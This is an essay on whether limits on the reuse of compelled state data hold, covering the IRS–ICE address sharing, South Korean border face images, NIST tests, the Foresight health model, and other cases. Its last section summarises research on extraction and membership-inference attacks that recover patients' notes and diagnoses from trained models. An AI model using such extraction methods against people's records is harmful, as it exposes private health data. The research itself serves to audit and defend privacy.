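The contact-tracing app's server held random keys from infected users but no list of their contacts, so police with a warrant for it could not have learned who attended a meeting. They could still seize a phone, but most of the codes on it would have meant little without the phones that sent them. In Singapore, by contrast, TraceTogether users who tested positive uploaded their contact records to the health ministry, which could identify the people in them.

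Officials in several countries had wanted a central record, which would have let epidemiologists see how infections spread and judge whether the warnings worked. Britain tested a centralised app on the Isle of Wight in May 2020, and Germany's health minister initially supported a centralised design. But Apple wouldn't relax its Bluetooth restrictions for centralised apps, even when the French government asked. Germany dropped the centralised design in April and Britain in June. This protected users, but it also meant that two companies, Apple and Google, had in effect overruled elected governments on a question of public health.

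Many German restaurants and bars used Luca, a private app that stored encrypted records of guests' visits on a central server. Health offices could unlock the records with a venue's help, but federal law barred using them for anything except tracing infections. In late 2021, police in Mainz were looking for witnesses to a fatal fall outside a bar. At their request, the local health office got the bar to release its guest data as though a guest had been infected, and police contacted 21 people. Prosecutors later apologised. The legal ban was clear and the encryption worked as designed, but neither stopped officials from misusing their legitimate means of unlocking the data. The Corona-Warn-App also had a check-in function, but it kept the visits on the user's phone, so the health office had no comparable records to unlock.

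### Tax secrecy after Watergate

Tax authorities can't work this way, because they need a central record of who earned what. Before 1976, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shared about 80 million transcripts a year with other agencies, according to a 2026 court brief by 115 Members of Congress who support the groups now suing the IRS. One senator called the IRS a "lending library". President Nixon's White House had used tax information to harass people on its "enemies list". After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed section 6103 of the tax code, which makes tax returns and related information confidential unless a listed exception applies.

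The Senate's report on the bill justified this on the grounds that citizens are "compelled by our tax laws to disclose" the information, so it deserved essentially the same privacy as papers in their homes.

Investigators of non-tax crimes normally need a judge's order to see what a taxpayer put on a return. Section 6103(i)(2) requires no such order, but it covers only information that came from other sources. An address usually comes from the taxpayer, but Congress decided in 1978 that a taxpayer's identity, including the address, would not count as taxpayer-supplied information under this provision. According to the brief, Congress made the change because the IRS might otherwise have been unable to say whose records it was passing on.

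The exception requires the head of the requesting agency or another senior official to submit a written request giving the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the legal authority for the investigation and the specific reason the information is relevant. Only staff "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information, and they may use it only for that case.

An agency must therefore give the IRS a person's address before it can get one from the IRS. This makes sense when investigators already have a suspect and want to know whether the IRS has a newer address, but it makes the exception a poor tool for finding large numbers of people who have moved. The IRS's manual treated requests that sought only an address as invalid.

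In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted the IRS to supply addresses for about 500,000 men suspected of not registering for a possible military draft. The House of Representatives had already removed from a bill a clause authorising such transfers. The Treasury's general counsel warned that using the existing exception would look like a challenge to Congress, and the IRS's deputy chief counsel advised that refusing was more defensible. In 2006 two amendments to give immigration authorities some tax information failed in Congress.

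### The IRS and ICE

In April 2025 the treasury and homeland security secretaries signed an agreement to share tax information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for criminal investigations. The acting head of the IRS resigned over the agreement, according to Hussein (2026) in *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE ‘approximately 42,695 times.’* Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the IRS began processing ICE's requests that July.

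ICE sent a file asking for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that, for most of the people the IRS found, a program compared the name and social security number in ICE's file with the IRS's records. If they matched, the IRS released the address. It checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a postcode, and didn't compare ICE's address with its own. According to the appeals court, quoted in Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns*, "any random five or nine digits" would pass this test.

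The IRS released 47,289 addresses, about 3.7 per cent of those requested. The law did little to prevent the release of the other 96 per cent, since the IRS was trying to match everyone in the file. According to *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026), a press release from the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which backed the lawsuit, the responses went to a single ICE employee whom ICE had named as the contact for all 1.28 million requests. The government argued that an employee could be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with a broad look at data, but on that reading the requirement of personal engagement would exclude hardly anyone.

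On 21 November 2025, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington blocked the IRS's address-sharing policy in a case brought by the Center for Taxpayer Rights, a non-profit, with unions and a small-business organisation. She barred the IRS from sharing more addresses unless it strictly complied with section 6103(i)(2).

In February 2026 the IRS told the courts that some of ICE's address fields had contained entries such as "Unknown Address" or lacked a street name. It estimated that this affected fewer than 5 per cent of the people whose addresses it had released, or at most about 2,400. Kollar-Kotelly counted about 42,695 violations, one for each address the IRS had released by matching names and numbers without first checking that ICE had supplied an address. Most of ICE's requests may have contained a usable address, so a proper check might still have allowed many of the same disclosures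 if ICE had met the other conditions.

### Why two rulings from one court differ

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled on the data sharing twice in 2026 and seemed to reach opposite results. On 24 February it refused to block the agreement in a case brought by Centro de Trabajadores Unidos, an immigrant workers' group, and other non-profits. On 8 September it upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order. Judge Patricia Millett sat on both panels and joined both opinions.

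The February case concerned the agreement as written, and the court noted that it was not ruling on what the IRS had actually done. The groups argued that section 6103(i)(2) did not allow an agency to ask for addresses alone, or on such a scale. Government lawyers acknowledged that a programme this large was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026). But the court found that the statute clearly allows the IRS to release an address if it receives a complete request. It found the legislative history inconclusive and gave little weight to the IRS's earlier interpretation. The agreement also created no new legal duties, so the groups couldn't challenge it as a final agency decision.

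The September case was about what the IRS had done. The matching procedure had departed from the agreement, which made it a decision a court could review. It broke the statute because it did not require ICE to give any address and did not restrict the information to staff working on each case. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the court's conclusion that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code. The court called the government's complaint that the order would obstruct law enforcement "a gripe with Congress".

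The rulings are consistent and allow ICE to obtain addresses, possibly in large numbers, if every request meets the statutory conditions. ICE may use an address only for the criminal investigation, and deportation is usually a civil matter. The conditions make mass requests slow and expensive, but immigration investigators can still obtain tax addresses, so the protection is weaker than the one in the IRS's old manual.

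The Washington order stops further sharing by the IRS, but ICE was not a party to that case and already had the addresses. A separate order, issued by a federal court in Massachusetts on 5 February 2026, bars ICE and its parent department from viewing, copying or using them. By then ICE had held the addresses for months with no court order against using them. The government appealed to the First Circuit, where judges suggested at a hearing on 7 October that the administration's reading could let it target almost anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

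Courts enforced the limit by stopping the policy before the IRS could release more addresses, but the agency had already given ICE more than 47,000. In the September opinion, the court described unlawful disclosures as likely "difficult or impossible to remedy".

### What the refusals relied on

Precise wording made the clearest difference. A German court ordered the seizure of toll data when the law contained only a general promise of exclusive use, but prosecutors could not use such data after parliament explicitly prohibited seizure. Congress similarly added explicit protection for companies' copies of census forms. Section 6103 was less absolute, but it listed specific conditions that judges could check. Judges can establish whether a request contains an address much more easily than whether two purposes are compatible. However, an agency that fails to meet a listed condition can correct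 its paperwork and ask again.

The wording of a limit matters only if someone can get a court to apply it. People facing the German census could complain directly. In the tax case, most of the people whose addresses the IRS released probably don't know about it, so organisations had to show that the policy harmed the organisations themselves. The government argued that they had suffered no injury that gave them standing, the right to bring the case (Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*). The organisations answered that fear of the policy kept clients away from their services (Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*). The appeals court accepted that they had standing (Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*), without which it could not have upheld the order, however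 clear the violation.

Timing also depended on publicity. The German census plans were in a published law, so the Court could intervene before the count. The IRS and ICE had announced their agreement, but outsiders couldn't see the matching procedure, which contained the defects.

The evidence that penalties hold the limits is weaker. Under federal law, tax officials can be imprisoned for unlawfully disclosing returns, but the IRS still released the addresses. The offence requires a wilful disclosure, and an employee who follows an agreement signed by two cabinet secretaries can plausibly claim to have acted in good faith. The appeals court tried to remove that excuse by warning that the IRS was now "on notice twice over". Penalties may work better when an outsider makes an unusual demand, as in Colorado Springs, because employees then have a personal reason to refuse and no superior telling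 them to comply.

None of the main custodians in these cases was fully independent. The Census Bureau belongs to the Commerce Department and the IRS to the Treasury, and the acting IRS commissioner's resignation did not stop the agreement. Independent people outside the custodians mattered more. A data protection commissioner prompted the toll amendment, and judges with secure tenure stopped the German census and the IRS's procedure. In 1982 the Treasury's own lawyers were enough to hold the limit, but the administration at the time was willing to take their advice.

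Not having the data was the most reliable protection, because it did not depend on how officials behaved later. The Mainz case shows this, since German law imposed a strict ban for both apps but only one had records that a health office could unlock. This protection works only when the original task doesn't require a central record. Most compelled data is collected for tasks that do, such as treating hospital patients, so it depends on the other protections.

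### Why refusals are hard to count

Nobody knows how often these limits hold. A refused request usually ends with a letter or phone call that neither side makes public, while a transfer of 47,000 addresses leads to lawsuits and headlines. If agencies make 100 improper requests, custodians refuse 90, and journalists learn of half the successful requests but only one in thirty refusals, the public record will show five failures and three refusals. A limit that held 90 per cent of the time would then appear to fail more often than it held.

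Deterrence adds to the undercount of cases in which the limits held. German detectives who know that the law forbids seizing toll data have little reason to ask for it, so the ban probably prevents many requests without leaving any record. But the most successful secret transfers also go unrecorded. Custodians also like to publicise their refusals, and much of what is known about census secrecy comes from the bureau's own accounts.

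A tally of cases therefore can't show how safe compelled data is. Comparisons that hold most things constant, such as the toll law before and after its 2004 amendment, are better evidence. An official register of requests, including those that custodians refused, would provide the missing numbers, but only if agencies recorded informal approaches, which they have the most reason to leave out.

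## State records already used to train models

The Home Office asked for pupils' addresses to find particular families. Developers training a model on state records want millions of records and usually don't care who is in them. A person whose photograph or diagnosis they use may never feel any effect, which makes training easier to defend than passing an address to immigration officers, but also harder to notice.

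### Airport photographs in South Korea

South Korea's Justice Ministry, which runs border control, collects face images from foreign visitors. By 2018 it held more than 200 million pictures of about 90 million foreigners. In April 2019 it agreed with the Ministry of Science and ICT to develop an "AI identification and tracking system" by 2022. The Justice Ministry supplied face images with each traveller's nationality, gender and age, and the science ministry passed them to private companies, according to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process* (2021).

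Incheon airport's existing automatic gates compare one face with one passport picture. The new system was meant to pick a face out of a camera feed and search the ministry's whole database for it, so that passengers could enter without scanning a passport. Developers were also training it to detect people behaving "unusually". In 2020 the ministry put 88 cameras around the airport's immigration area and planned for 400. In 2021 the project began collecting video of real passengers there.

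Reports disagree about how many images the companies received. Documents that the ministries gave to Park Joo-min, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, list about 120 million images of foreigners, of which the companies used 100 million for training and 20 million for testing. They also list about 57.6 million items of face data from South Koreans, for which Hankyoreh gives no split. The total is about 178 million, which newspapers rounded down to 170 million. Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data* has 170 million in its subheading but 1.7 billion in its text. The larger figure must be an error, since it is more than eight times the ministry's entire stock of foreigners' images. One headline indexed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 441* refers to 170 million travellers, but the figure is for images, and a frequent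 visitor may appear several times.

The foreigners had to be photographed to enter the country. Immigration law didn't let the ministry collect face images from South Korean citizens at the border, so it used pictures that citizens had agreed to provide since 2008 when they signed up for the automatic gates to get a shorter queue.

The Justice Ministry admitted that it had asked nobody for consent. After taking advice from a law firm, it argued that it had collected the images to confirm travellers' identities and was now using them to develop a better way to do that. South Korean law allows use without consent "within the scope reasonably related to the initial purpose of the collection", which is close to the European concept of compatible use. But the law also treats biometric identifiers as sensitive data that normally require separate consent.

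The ministry's argument works fairly well for a more accurate passport gate but less well for the system it was building. A traveller who looks into a camera at the desk expects an officer to check who she is, but has no reason to expect that her picture will help software follow people across a hall and judge how they behave. The government had mentioned the project in a June 2019 press release without explaining what data it would use or who would develop the system.

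Park accepted that the system might make immigration checks easier but called for an immediate review of its legality. Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights, a campaign group, said it was hard to find any international precedent for giving companies real immigration data in this way. Other groups demanded that the government stop.

The training project ended in December 2021, two months after the story broke, and the government destroyed the face data in March 2022. In April the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection regulator, largely accepted the ministry's reading of the law. It found that using the data to train immigration screening software fell within the purpose of immigration screening, and it treated the companies as the ministry's contractors. It fined the ministry 1 million won, then about $800, for failing to tell the public that it had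 contracted out the work.

People whose data the ministry had used filed two constitutional complaints, in December 2021 and July 2022. On 26 February 2026 the Constitutional Court unanimously dismissed both without deciding whether the project had been lawful. According to Asia Business Daily, the court reasoned that the complainants no longer had an interest for it to protect, because the project was over, the data no longer existed and the justice minister had no plans for anything similar.

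The complainants could hardly have acted faster, since the public learned the details in October 2021 and the project was finished or about to finish when the first complaint reached the court. Germany's Constitutional Court avoided this problem in 1983 by hearing complaints about the census before the count. Early review suits model training even better, because training may take only days and a custodian can then delete the data and argue that nothing is left to decide.

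The algorithms that the 24 companies trained on the images may well still exist. The court's reported reasons deal only with the images and the project, and the regulator's penalty was a fine. It is not publicly known whether the companies deleted the algorithms, handed them to the government or built them into other products. Nobody with authority seems to have publicly asked the technical question of whether deleting the images would remove their influence from a model already trained on them.

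Judged by the same measure as the other cases, purpose limitation took effect late, and only because of embarrassment. The regulator's interpretation still stands, so another ministry could cite it to justify training on its own records.

### Mugshots and visa photographs in American tests

South Korea used 20 million of its images only for testing, which carries less risk than training. A test runs a finished model on new pictures and counts its mistakes, without changing the model's weights. The United States has tested face recognition on compelled photographs for years.

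The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, runs the main tests of face recognition algorithms. Its 2019 report on how accuracy varies between groups of people used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and included mugshots, visa photographs, and photographs from immigration benefit applications and border crossings. Developers sent NIST 189 algorithms, which the agency ran on its own computers, so the developers never received the photographs.

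NIST's test was useful because it showed that many algorithms wrongly matched two different people far more often when they were African or East Asian than when they were Eastern European, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often. A police force that buys face recognition needs to know this, and developers couldn't have been trusted to measure it themselves. A test set of volunteers might also have missed the problem if few of them came from the groups the software handled worst.

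NIST has also released some smaller sets that developers can download, including mugshots of people who had been arrested more than once and had since died. Developers can use these files to improve their software as well as to test it. In a 2019 article for Slate, the researchers Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont objected that the testing programme relied on people who had never agreed to take part and were often in no position to complain. American law gives these people little help, because the Privacy Act doesn't cover most foreign visa applicants and privacy rights mostly end at death.

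NIST still runs the tests. It uses the software on the photographs itself instead of distributing them, a protection that the downloadable datasets lack.

### Foresight and 57 million patients

Researchers at University College London and King's College London built the first version of Foresight from the records of about 1.5 million London patients. For the national version, they used de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. *Foresight*, the researchers' slides (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, 2025), gives a figure of about 8 billion events.

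The model processes a medical history much as a chatbot processes a sentence. Software turns each patient's record into a sequence of codes for fixed characteristics, age, calendar time, diagnoses, procedures and other events. In training, the model learns to predict the next code. Researchers then estimate a patient's future by having the model continue the sequence many times. If 80 of 1,000 continuations include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 8 per cent.

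According to the slides, the researchers borrowed the design of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, but started with random weights and a vocabulary of medical codes. Everything in Foresight's weights therefore comes from patients' records, and none of it from what Meta's model had learned from the web. Press reports were less precise and described Foresight as built on Llama 2. ZME Science, for example, called it "based on" that model.

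It is also a small model. Its 243 million weights, at four bytes each, would take up about one gigabyte, which fits easily on a phone. Training took four days on eight graphics processors, so a run could start and finish between the meetings of an oversight committee that meets every few weeks.

Chris Tomlinson, one of the lead researchers, argued that a model can benefit all patients only if its training data includes patients like them. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* quotes him on minority groups and rare diseases, which research often leaves out. The number of records supports his argument for rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about 15 of the 1.5 million London records, too few for a model to learn much from, but in about 570 of the national records.

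The records and the model stayed in NHS England's secure data environment, and no results could leave until NHS staff had checked them. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data, the model or its results. Members of the public helped review the project.

The benefits are harder to assess, because the team had published no checked results when NHS England stopped the work. Its case study still claimed that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery".

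Doctors objected to Foresight over permission to use its GP records, which came from the pandemic collection that the NHS had promised to use only for Covid-19. On 29 May 2025, weeks after the project's launch publicity, the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners emailed NHS England to ask it to pause Foresight and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.

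David Wrigley of the BMA said GPs hadn't known that anyone was using the pandemic data to train an AI model (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). RCGP chair Kamila Hawthorne accepted that AI could improve care and reduce GPs' workload, but warned that losing patients' trust would undermine those gains (RCGP, 2025). NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it (Pulse, *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

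The two arguments hardly overlap, because the project could have gone beyond its permission even if the researchers are right about both the science and the security.

### Was Foresight Covid research?

The researchers knew the data was available only for Covid-related research and repeated this several times in their slides. They planned to test the model on the "direct and indirect" effects of Covid by predicting the risk of about 1,500 diseases, both in the 30 days after an infection and over the whole of 2023. Predicting risk just after an infection is plainly Covid research. Whether the predictions for all of 2023 also qualify depends on how broadly "indirect" is read. The pandemic disrupted nearly all medical care, so one could connect almost any illness in 2023 with it, and a restriction read that broadly would exclude very little.

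Only one of the three aims listed in the slides mentions Covid. The other two were to show that the NHS could train AI models on national data and to stimulate debate about using its data to improve care for everyone. The researchers also said openly that they were exploring how to extend the model beyond Covid. I think the pandemic was partly a genuine subject of the research and partly the condition for getting the data.

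NHS England said that the GP profession's advisory group had reviewed the agreement that gave the researchers access. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a submission to the ICO by the campaign group medConfidential, cites published minutes showing that the advisory group discussed the application in June 2020 and July 2021, before Foresight began in 2023. Both accounts can be true, because the agreement covered a broad programme of research on Covid and heart disease, and many later projects ran under it.

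The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK, approved those later projects through its own board. Doctors' representatives had accepted an emergency programme, and three years later it included a generative model of the whole population, which they learned about from the publicity. This looks like function creep in Koops's sense. According to medConfidential, NHS England ended the delegated approvals on 5 June 2025 and sent the charity's pending projects to its own independent advisers, who at first declined to support most of them. medConfidential is a determined critic of the charity, but it bases this account on NHS England's minutes. It adds in a later post, *The Adolescent Health Study*, that Foresight itself never went to those advisers.

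### The claim that the records were anonymous

The purpose limitation rule didn't apply to the training if the patients' records were anonymous, which was NHS England's position, according to medConfidential. NHS England's public register described similar data as "Anonymised - ICO Code Compliant", referring to a code from 2012, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called the Foresight data "anonymised". NHS England's page on the project used the weaker term "de-identified".

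NHS England had replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code but left the dates of medical events, which can identify a patient. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. If all three births fell in the five years that the records cover, there are hundreds of millions of possible combinations of dates. Far fewer women had three births in that period, so anyone who knows her children's birthdays could probably find her record and read the rest of it. Under the ICO's guidance, data with names replaced by codes remain personal data.

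NHS England could still connect the records to patients, so they weren't anonymous in its hands. It could argue strongly that the risk was low, because researchers worked in a locked system where they had no way to look up children's birthdays and every reason not to try. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), NHS England, the ICO and the researchers all agreed by 2026 that the data was personal.

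The Covid-only rule applied to the pandemic dataset even if anonymisation meant the records no longer counted as personal data. The rule came from a ministerial direction and from promises to GPs and patients.

### What the regulator decided, and where Foresight is now

The ICO investigated after a complaint from the BMA, but its report does not appear to be public. The ICO's disclosure log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it.

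A post by medConfidential gives the fullest account of the ICO's conclusions, but it is second-hand and hostile to the project. According to the post, the ICO found that NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, was legally responsible for the data, so the complaint against the charity fell away. The ICO also accepted that Foresight was a Covid project because NHS England had accepted the charity's assurance that it was. But the post also refers to ICO findings that the charity hadn't followed NHS England's rules. These statements can be reconciled if the ICO treated a breach of those rules as a matter for NHS England. None of this is a clear ruling on whether training on the data was lawful.

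The project is still paused. In an August 2026 paper quoted by medConfidential, the researchers say they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, and had made a first assessment of its predictions. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. medConfidential says the model was in a locked folder there in July 2025.

Wes Streeting's direction of February 2026 covers only participants in approved studies (NHS England, 2026). Foresight models the whole population, so it can't meet that condition.

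The limit on Foresight took effect only after researchers had trained the model, but before any doctor had used it on a patient. The pause could work because the model was still in a system that NHS England controlled, so one organisation could shut off access to both the records and the weights. South Korea's government could promise to shut off access only to the images, not to the models trained on them.

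### Registers in Denmark and Norway

Danish researchers used the same technique on an even wider range of records and met little resistance. Denmark keeps registers of its residents' jobs, incomes, addresses and medical diagnoses, and residents cannot opt out. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), by Germans Savcisens and colleagues, describes life2vec, a model trained on register data covering about six million people. The model represents each life as a sequence of dated events, such as a new job or a hospital visit.

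The researchers used the model to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 2015. In a test group where half had died, it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. That accuracy is impressive for research but would be a poor basis for decisions about individuals. Sune Lehmann, who led the project, said that insurers shouldn't use such a model.

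Danish law allows researchers to use sensitive records without consent for studies of significant public importance, and bars anyone from using the data later for other purposes. The life2vec team worked on the systems of Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, and the model stayed there. Training life2vec was therefore a use the law was meant to allow, much more clearly than training Foresight was. But nobody seems to have tested the ban on other uses, for example by asking to screen pension applicants with the model, so life2vec doesn't show that the ban would hold.

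Norway's welfare agency, NAV, wanted to train a model on the records of people who had been off sick to help its own caseworkers predict how long new absences would last. When an employee has been off sick for several months, NAV must decide whether to call a meeting with the employee and the employer. Many of these meetings prove unnecessary because the employee is about to return to work.

NAV, Norway's welfare agency, took its plan for a model to support decisions about people on sick leave to a "sandbox" run by Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, where organisations can get advice on a project without facing enforcement. In a report published in January 2022, the authority distinguished between using personal data to develop a model and using it to run one, which developers tend to treat as the same thing. It concluded that NAV probably had legal authority to use the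 model for people currently off sick, because the law already required NAV to make those decisions. It was much less sure that the same law let NAV develop the model with the files of thousands of former claimants, since their cases were closed and they had nothing to gain from it. It advised that parliament should give clearer authority.

It is reasonable to want a legislature to approve NAV's plan first, because the plan would have drawn systematically on health-related records from a large part of the workforce. NAV had a good argument that it needed no new statute, since welfare agencies have always learned from old cases and caseworkers can remember theirs without one. But a caseworker remembers only a few dozen people, and only until retirement. NAV had not put the model into service when the authority reported.

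### Europol's bulk data

Legislators can also remove a limit soon after a regulator enforces it. Europol, the EU's police agency, receives huge files from national forces, such as the contents of seized phones and servers. Its 2016 regulation let it process data only on defined groups, including suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses. But seized files contain data on many people outside these groups, and Europol kept such files for years without sorting them.

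The European Data Protection Supervisor criticised this practice in 2020. In January 2022 it announced an order requiring Europol to delete data it had held for more than six months without linking the people in it to crime. Europol got a year to sort its existing files, which the Guardian reported came to at least four petabytes (four million gigabytes). Europol objected, correctly, that serious investigations often last far longer than six months, and national police forces wanted it to keep the material.

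An amended regulation took effect in June 2022, before the year was up. It gave Europol longer to sort new files and let it keep much of the old data if the countries that had supplied it agreed. The Supervisor complained that the changes retroactively legalised what it had just found unlawful and asked the EU's General Court to annul the provisions. In September 2023 the court dismissed the case because the Supervisor had no right to bring it, and the Supervisor appealed.

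The amended regulation also let Europol use personal data to train algorithms in research and innovation projects. The agency must inform the Supervisor first, work in a separate computer environment and delete the data when the project ends. It may not take measures against people whose data it uses as a result of the project. These conditions are stricter than any that applied in South Korea, but the duty to delete does not cover the trained algorithm.

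In 2020 French police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and Europol received a large body of messages. Documents that journalists later obtained show that Europol began developing machine-learning models to help analysts sort them. The Supervisor examined this work in 2021 and found that Europol had documented it poorly. Europol reportedly never used the models in its operations. This evidence does not show that Europol trained models on all the bulk data that the Supervisor had ordered it to sort and delete.

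### German police laws

Some German states have amended their police laws to allow AI training. Hamburg did so in early 2025, and Baden-Württemberg and Berlin followed later that year. Broadly, the new provisions let police use personal data they already hold to develop, train and test software. Officers should anonymise or disguise the data first, but if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, they may use it unaltered.

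Police files cover many people who have done nothing wrong, including burglary victims, witnesses and people who reported a noisy neighbour. Data protection officials and civil liberties groups objected that these people had no reason to expect their records to be used for training, and that the exception for data that would take disproportionate effort to anonymise could become the normal practice. This is plausible because the detail that makes a case file hard to anonymise also makes it useful for training.

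Supporters can answer that software trained on invented cases may make more mistakes with real ones, and that police would otherwise buy products trained on data nobody in Germany can inspect. Training also leads to no direct action against anyone in the files. These points would matter if the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the laws. The Court asks whether the state could collect the data again for the new purpose, and the state could hardly force a burglary victim to make a statement just to improve police software. But the Court developed that test for cases where officials learn something about people, and a state could argue that training is different.

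### What stopped or permitted each project

| Project | Basis for using the data | What stopped or restricted it |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean border system | Same purpose as immigration screening | Press reports and protest, after training |
| NIST face recognition tests | Government testing of software | Nobody stopped it, but most images stay with NIST |
| Foresight | Covid research | Doctors' bodies, after training |
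| life2vec | Research exemption | Nobody tried to stop it; model stays with the statistics office |
| NAV sick-leave model | Existing welfare law | Regulator advised seeking clearer authority |
| Europol | Amended EU regulation | Regulator's deletion order, which legislators largely overrode |
| German police software | New state laws | Conditions in the laws themselves |

No court stopped any of these projects, whereas in the German census and American tax records cases, judges intervened while officials were still planning the census or sharing the records. A judge can recognise the injury to a person whose address goes to immigration officers, but someone whose photograph was one of 178 million can't easily show an injury and may not find out until the training is over. In South Korea and England, journalists and doctors reacted within weeks of learning what had happened, but the developers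 had already trained their models.

Most custodians got permission by describing the purpose broadly. They counted software that tracks passengers as "immigration screening" and a forecast of 1,500 diseases as "Covid research." The regulators in both countries seem to have accepted these descriptions, which suggests that a compatibility rule gives little protection if the custodian can choose how broadly to state the original purpose.

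Datatilsynet took a better approach. It treated training as a use of data that needed its own justification, even though the finished model would serve an old and legitimate task. Under that approach, the South Korean ministry would have had to explain why improving its software justified using about 178 million face images without consent, whatever the software was for. The German states and the EU have at least addressed that issue openly, but they did so with general permissions that cover models nobody has yet described.

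## What a trained model keeps, and whether it can be removed

South Korea's government destroyed its airport photographs in 2022, but the algorithms that companies had trained on them may still contain information about the people photographed. A model can retain details about an individual, such as a diagnosis or a passage from a doctor's note. It also learns patterns about groups, such as which illnesses tend to precede heart failure, and can apply them to people whose records were not in its training data. Most methods for removing data from a model target the individual details and leave the patterns in place.

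### Getting one patient's record out of a model

In an extraction attack, the attacker prompts a model until it reproduces a memorised passage. Membership inference only tests whether the developer used a particular record in training. The attacker already has all or part of the record, and often checks whether the model is unusually confident about it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, a language model trained on web pages. Researchers have since run similar attacks on models trained on health records.

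In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a general-purpose, nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. The notes still contained names, and an ethics board had waived the requirement for patient consent. The researchers then simulated attackers who knew different amounts about a patient and had the model write a note about that person.

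Attackers who knew only public facts about a patient, such as age, occupation and marital status, generated notes in which, on average, less than 5 per cent of the text matched the patient's real notes word for word. When they had the details on an appointment reminder, namely the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor and the practice, about 96 per cent of the generated notes contained at least one copied run of 30 or more tokens (words or pieces of words). The copied text came from nearly three different notes on average, so the details of one appointment gave access to other parts of the patient's history.

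The model also revealed diagnoses without copying the notes word for word. Given the appointment details, it scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Those scores cover only the generated notes that mentioned the condition, which made up about a third of the notes across all the attacks. To rule out good guessing, the researchers compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. Attacks using public facts did no better on one group than on the other, but with the appointment details, the average score over six diagnoses was 0.22 higher for patients whose notes were in the training data.

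The researchers designed the experiment to find something close to the worst case. Every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the data still included names. More than a third of the copied text was boilerplate, such as a standard line recording that a patient has no chest pain. They also tested the model before the further training that turns such models into chatbots. That training might suppress copying, or it might make the model more likely to answer an attacker. But appointment details are easy to get, since a patient's family or a billing clerk may have them.

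Models trained on medical codes seem to leak less than models trained on doctors' prose. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on de-identified hospital codes. On three kinds of sensitive diagnosis, the model scored between 0.55 and 0.62 when given only demographic facts, and between 0.72 and 0.75 when given the first 50 codes of a patient's record. A membership test on 10,000 records found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data, and the histories the model reconstructed best consisted mostly of routine blood tests.

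Foresight also works with codes, and it has only about four weights per patient, so it can't store most histories in full. The model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested had over 300,000 weights per patient, though many of those encoded general knowledge of language. These averages can mislead, however, because a model may retain little about nearly everyone and still retain a lot about a few people. The review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text. In a health dataset, those sequences would belong to patients with unusual illnesses, who are also the easiest to recognise.

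One way to find such patients is to plant something that only memory could explain. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, gave each patient a random label, A or B, and added it to the end of the record before training. The label has nothing to do with anybody's health, so a model can reliably predict it only by remembering the patient. They scored each patient like this:

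memorisation score = 2 × (probability the model gives the correct label) − 1

A score near 1 means that the model has memorised the label, while guesses average zero over many patients. The team deliberately overtrained a small model on 1,000 patients. Those patients' scores averaged 0.97, and the scores of 28,560 patients outside the training data averaged almost exactly zero. The test can therefore detect heavy memorisation, but this result doesn't show how much a normally trained health model memorises. Nobody has yet reported running the test on a national health model.

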